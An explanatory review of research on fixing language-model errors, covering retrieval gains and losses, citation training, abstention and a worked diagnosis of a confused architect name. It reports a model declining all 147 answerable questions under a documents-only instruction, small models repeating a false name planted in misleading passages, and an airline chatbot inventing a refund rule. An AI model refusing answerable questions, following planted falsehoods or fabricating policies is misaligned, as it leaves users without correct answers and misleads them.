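*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in three conditions on 1,186 chemistry questions that each required up to four linked facts. The models answered from memory, with all the necessary paragraphs provided at once, or by searching in steps and using each result to decide what to look for next. The last column shows the share of answers that were right from memory but wrong after searching.

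| Model | From memory (% right) | All paragraphs at once (% right) | Searching in steps (% right) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 14.1 |

The gains were much larger than the losses, even for Mistral Large, which lost about five right answers per 100 questions but gained 43 overall. On average, the models lost 6.7 per cent of the answers they had got right from memory.

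A model can also have the right paragraphs and fail to use them. GPT-4o answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly when given all the paragraphs, and 78 per cent when also told to reason step by step. Searching in steps raised this only to 82 per cent. For GPT-4o, most of the advantage of searching in steps could therefore have come from extra reasoning, although Astaraki and colleagues stress that searching in steps also helped.

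Documents also correct errors that aren't knowledge gaps. Adding two scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all the mix-ups in the study by Hu and colleagues, many of which involved facts the models knew. A program that used the profiles to check Llama 3.1 8B's answers afterward had an AUROC of 0.81 in its simpler form and 0.99 when it contrasted the two candidates. Correcting an error with a document therefore gives little evidence of whether the model lacked the fact, couldn't recall it or attached it to the wrong person.

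### When added documents cause errors

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, compared how documents affect questions a model can and can't already answer. With passages that contained the answer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 14.6 per cent of the questions it had previously failed. But it lost 41.6 per cent of the answers it had previously got right. The overall effect depends on how many questions fall into each group:

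net change = share not known × gain − share known × loss

Qwen knew 18.5 per cent of the answers, so the net change was 0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6, a gain of about 4 points. With passages from an ordinary search, the net change was a loss of 3 points.

The true losses are probably smaller. Pandey counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected words exactly, so a longer correct answer could count as lost. Looser scoring raised the 14.6 per cent to about 21. The passages only had to contain the answer's words, so a passage could mention the right year without describing what happened then. Most of the models also ran in a compressed form. But telling one of them to use the passage only if it helped made almost no difference, so the instruction to use the documents doesn't seem to be the main cause of the losses.

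The instruction clearly mattered in another experiment, described in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), where a model had to answer only from the documents it received. It named Colin Kaepernick's team correctly without documents but said it lacked information when the retrieved documents lacked the fact. Given accurate passages on other subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 attempts. Declining followed the instruction and would be the right behaviour for questions about an airline's refund policy. For well-known facts, it made the model about six points less accurate than having no documents, though the two conditions also differed in their instructions.

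Documents can also make a model less willing to decline. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 19 per cent. Declining less is an improvement when the documents contain the answer, but the models often answered wrongly when the documents were insufficient. For example, a passage saying only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient to establish which country he lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train to Marseille makes it sufficient. Joren and colleagues trained a simple program to decide when a model should decline, using both the model's confidence and a judgement of whether the documents were sufficient. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2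 to 10 per cent.

Models do worse when given false documents. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) had small models answer questions after reading misleading passages. Of their answers, 60 per cent repeated the false name planted in the passage and only 4 per cent were right.

Developers may supply documents for reasons other than accuracy. For *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, adding guideline passages lowered a small model's scores slightly and a larger model's scores more. The developers kept the passages because clinicians can check each claim against the guideline and the guidelines may contain a local dose that the model never learned.

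### Training models to cite sources

Retrieval provides a source for the reader to check, but doesn't show whether the model used it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger about a refund rule that didn't exist. If the airline had known that the answer didn't come from its policy documents, someone could have checked it. In the paper's tests, using the wrong source raised error rates by up to 70 per cent.

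A model can cite the documents it learned from only if training links each document's identity to its contents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) attached an identifier to each document during training, then taught the model to give the source document's identifier with its answers. The method worked on artificial biographies.

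Real documents are harder, because a question may paraphrase a fact or combine several. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adding a title to the end of each document mostly helps a model cite text it repeats word for word. They therefore had another model write practice questions in both directions, from a document to its facts and from a fact to its document. With Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this made citations more precise on every task than adding titles alone did, by up to 30.2 points. GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers than these small models but cited less reliably.

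Their software also allows the model to cite only titles in the collection. Under this rule, LLaMA-2 could not have invented its paper on detritivores, but it could still have cited the wrong paper from the collection.

For long answers, the researchers checked only whether the cited document supported the claim, which doesn't show that the model learned the claim from that document. Their fictional documents are a better test because the model could not have seen them before. Citations the model produced from its weights were better than citations from a search when the search results were poor, and worse when the results were good. Combining the two methods worked best overall.

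### Which fix for which error?

Evidence that a fix works is often stronger than evidence that it works better on one type of error than another. The table's last column rates only the second kind of evidence.

| Fix | Type it should suit | Main result | Evidence that the effect depends on type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying documents | Knowledge gap | Large gains, but some right answers lost | Weak: documents also correct recall failures and conflations |
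| Thinking | Recall failure | GPT-5 recovered 64% of encoded facts it couldn't recall directly and 17% of facts it hadn't encoded | Fairly strong: Calderon and colleagues compared both types, but some gains may come from inference |
| Restating or separating similar items | Conflation | Restating pairings corrected many mix-ups in prompts | Moderate: large effects, but some restatements contained the answer |
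| Permitting abstention | Forced fabrication | GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers on forms | Strong for GPT-5.5, weak for most open models |
| Rewarding abstention | Guessing learned in training | Penalties for errors make guessing score worse | Weak: a sound calculation, but no matched training trial |
| Recording sources | Invented or wrong citation | Up to 30.2 points more precise | Weak: nobody compared the effect on other types |

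The remedies that safety engineers use for people have rough counterparts for language models. A design constraint prevents slips by making the wrong action impossible, and allowing a model to give only real titles likewise prevents it from inventing them. A reminder helps with a lapse because the person already knows what to do, and thinking often helps a model in a similar way when it fails to recall a fact. In an extreme example from *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), adding one internal direction that contained nothing about capitals raised accuracy on one form of request from 0 to 92 per cent.

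Training is the usual remedy for people who make mistakes because they lack knowledge. For a model, further training on missing facts can damage its knowledge of similar facts, so supplying a document is often safer. Asking a witness whether they saw a detail themselves or heard someone mention it should help by making their judgment less hasty. The same kind of question may also help a model with a conversation that is still in the prompt, but not with a training document.

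The human evidence isn't necessarily stronger, because HSE relied on accident cases, whereas Kim's team counted the results of applying the same methods to different types of error.

### Diagnosing one wrong answer

Suppose a model says that Ada Finch designed a town hall, when the architect was Owen Hale. An engineer could run each of the following tests ten times. The names and counts are invented.

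| Test | Hypothetical result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations | Finch 10 | The error doesn't depend on random token choice |
| Reword the question | Finch 10 | Persistent so far by Kim's rule |
| Allow "I don't know" | Finch 9, declines 1 | Pressure is not the main cause |
| Turn on thinking | Hale 7, Finch 3 | The weights probably hold the fact |
| Ask what Finch designed | The library next door 10 | Finch is a real and similar competitor |
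| Ask again, noting that Finch designed the library | Hale 8, Finch 2 | The two buildings were probably mixed up |
| Add a page from the city archive | Hale 10 | The model can use a document |

The error is probably a recall failure, specifically a conflation. Thinking and the note about the library both help, even though neither supplies Hale's name. The test with the archive page comes last because it would probably succeed whatever the cause, so it mainly shows that a search would work as a fallback.

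Kim's rule would instead label the error openly uncertain because of the single "I don't know", even though the model named Finch nine times out of ten when allowed to decline. Counts are therefore more informative than a rule that depends on one response.

If the model had answered Finch every time it used thinking, the engineer could give it an article about the town hall that stops just before the architect's name, as in Calderon's encoding test. If the model still got the name wrong, a knowledge gap would be more likely, and the obvious fix would be to give it a document that includes the name.

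### Is diagnosis worth the cost?

The sequence isn't worth using for one important question, because it takes 70 runs and looking up the architect takes one search. The engineer also needs the right answer before starting, and that answer already solves the user's problem.

A developer choosing fixes for a whole service is in a different position. Suppose, again with invented prices, that the service answers a million questions a month and that search and thinking together add half a cent to the cost of each. Using both on every question would cost $5,000 a month. Running all seven tests on 200 wrong answers would take 14,000 runs, which would cost $70 at half a cent each. If the results let the service skip both fixes on 60 per cent of questions, it would save $3,000 a month. The staff time needed to establish the 200 right answers would probably cost far more than the runs.

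The number of tokens a model writes varies widely with the method, and repeated searches multiply it. In the chemistry tests, GPT-4o wrote about 9 tokens per answer from memory and 449 when it searched in steps, while GPT-5 wrote 1,565 and 5,593. With all the right paragraphs, GPT-5 wrote only 713, so good documents can shorten a model's thinking.

Applying every fix at once can also lower accuracy. Retrieved documents can lead a model to replace right answers with wrong ones and make it less likely to decline to answer, and a safeguard that made a model ignore users' false claims also made it reject all their corrections. But when a capable model has a good collection to search, as in the chemistry tests, searching on every question is a sensible default. Identifying the type of error first is more useful when the model is small, the documents are unreliable or users need quick answers.

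Kim and colleagues recommend trying other wordings of a question before adding outside knowledge. In their review of 91 papers on hallucination, 15 per cent concluded that some errors needed outside knowledge or retraining, and 11 per cent did so without testing other wordings. Such studies could test ten rewordings per question with little extra effort.

Using types to choose a fix while a user waits is harder, because Kim's labels depend on knowing the right answer. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing by detected signals instead. A system would change how the model picks tokens when it detects uncertainty, improve the prompt when it detects contradictions, and use a search or further training when it detects outdated information. Kim's results suggest this would often fail for persistent errors, since detectors missed half of those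 that remained after the models could say "I don't know". A direct test would compare the accuracy and cost of three systems on the same questions: one that applies no fix, one that applies every fix, and one that picks a fix from the predicted type.
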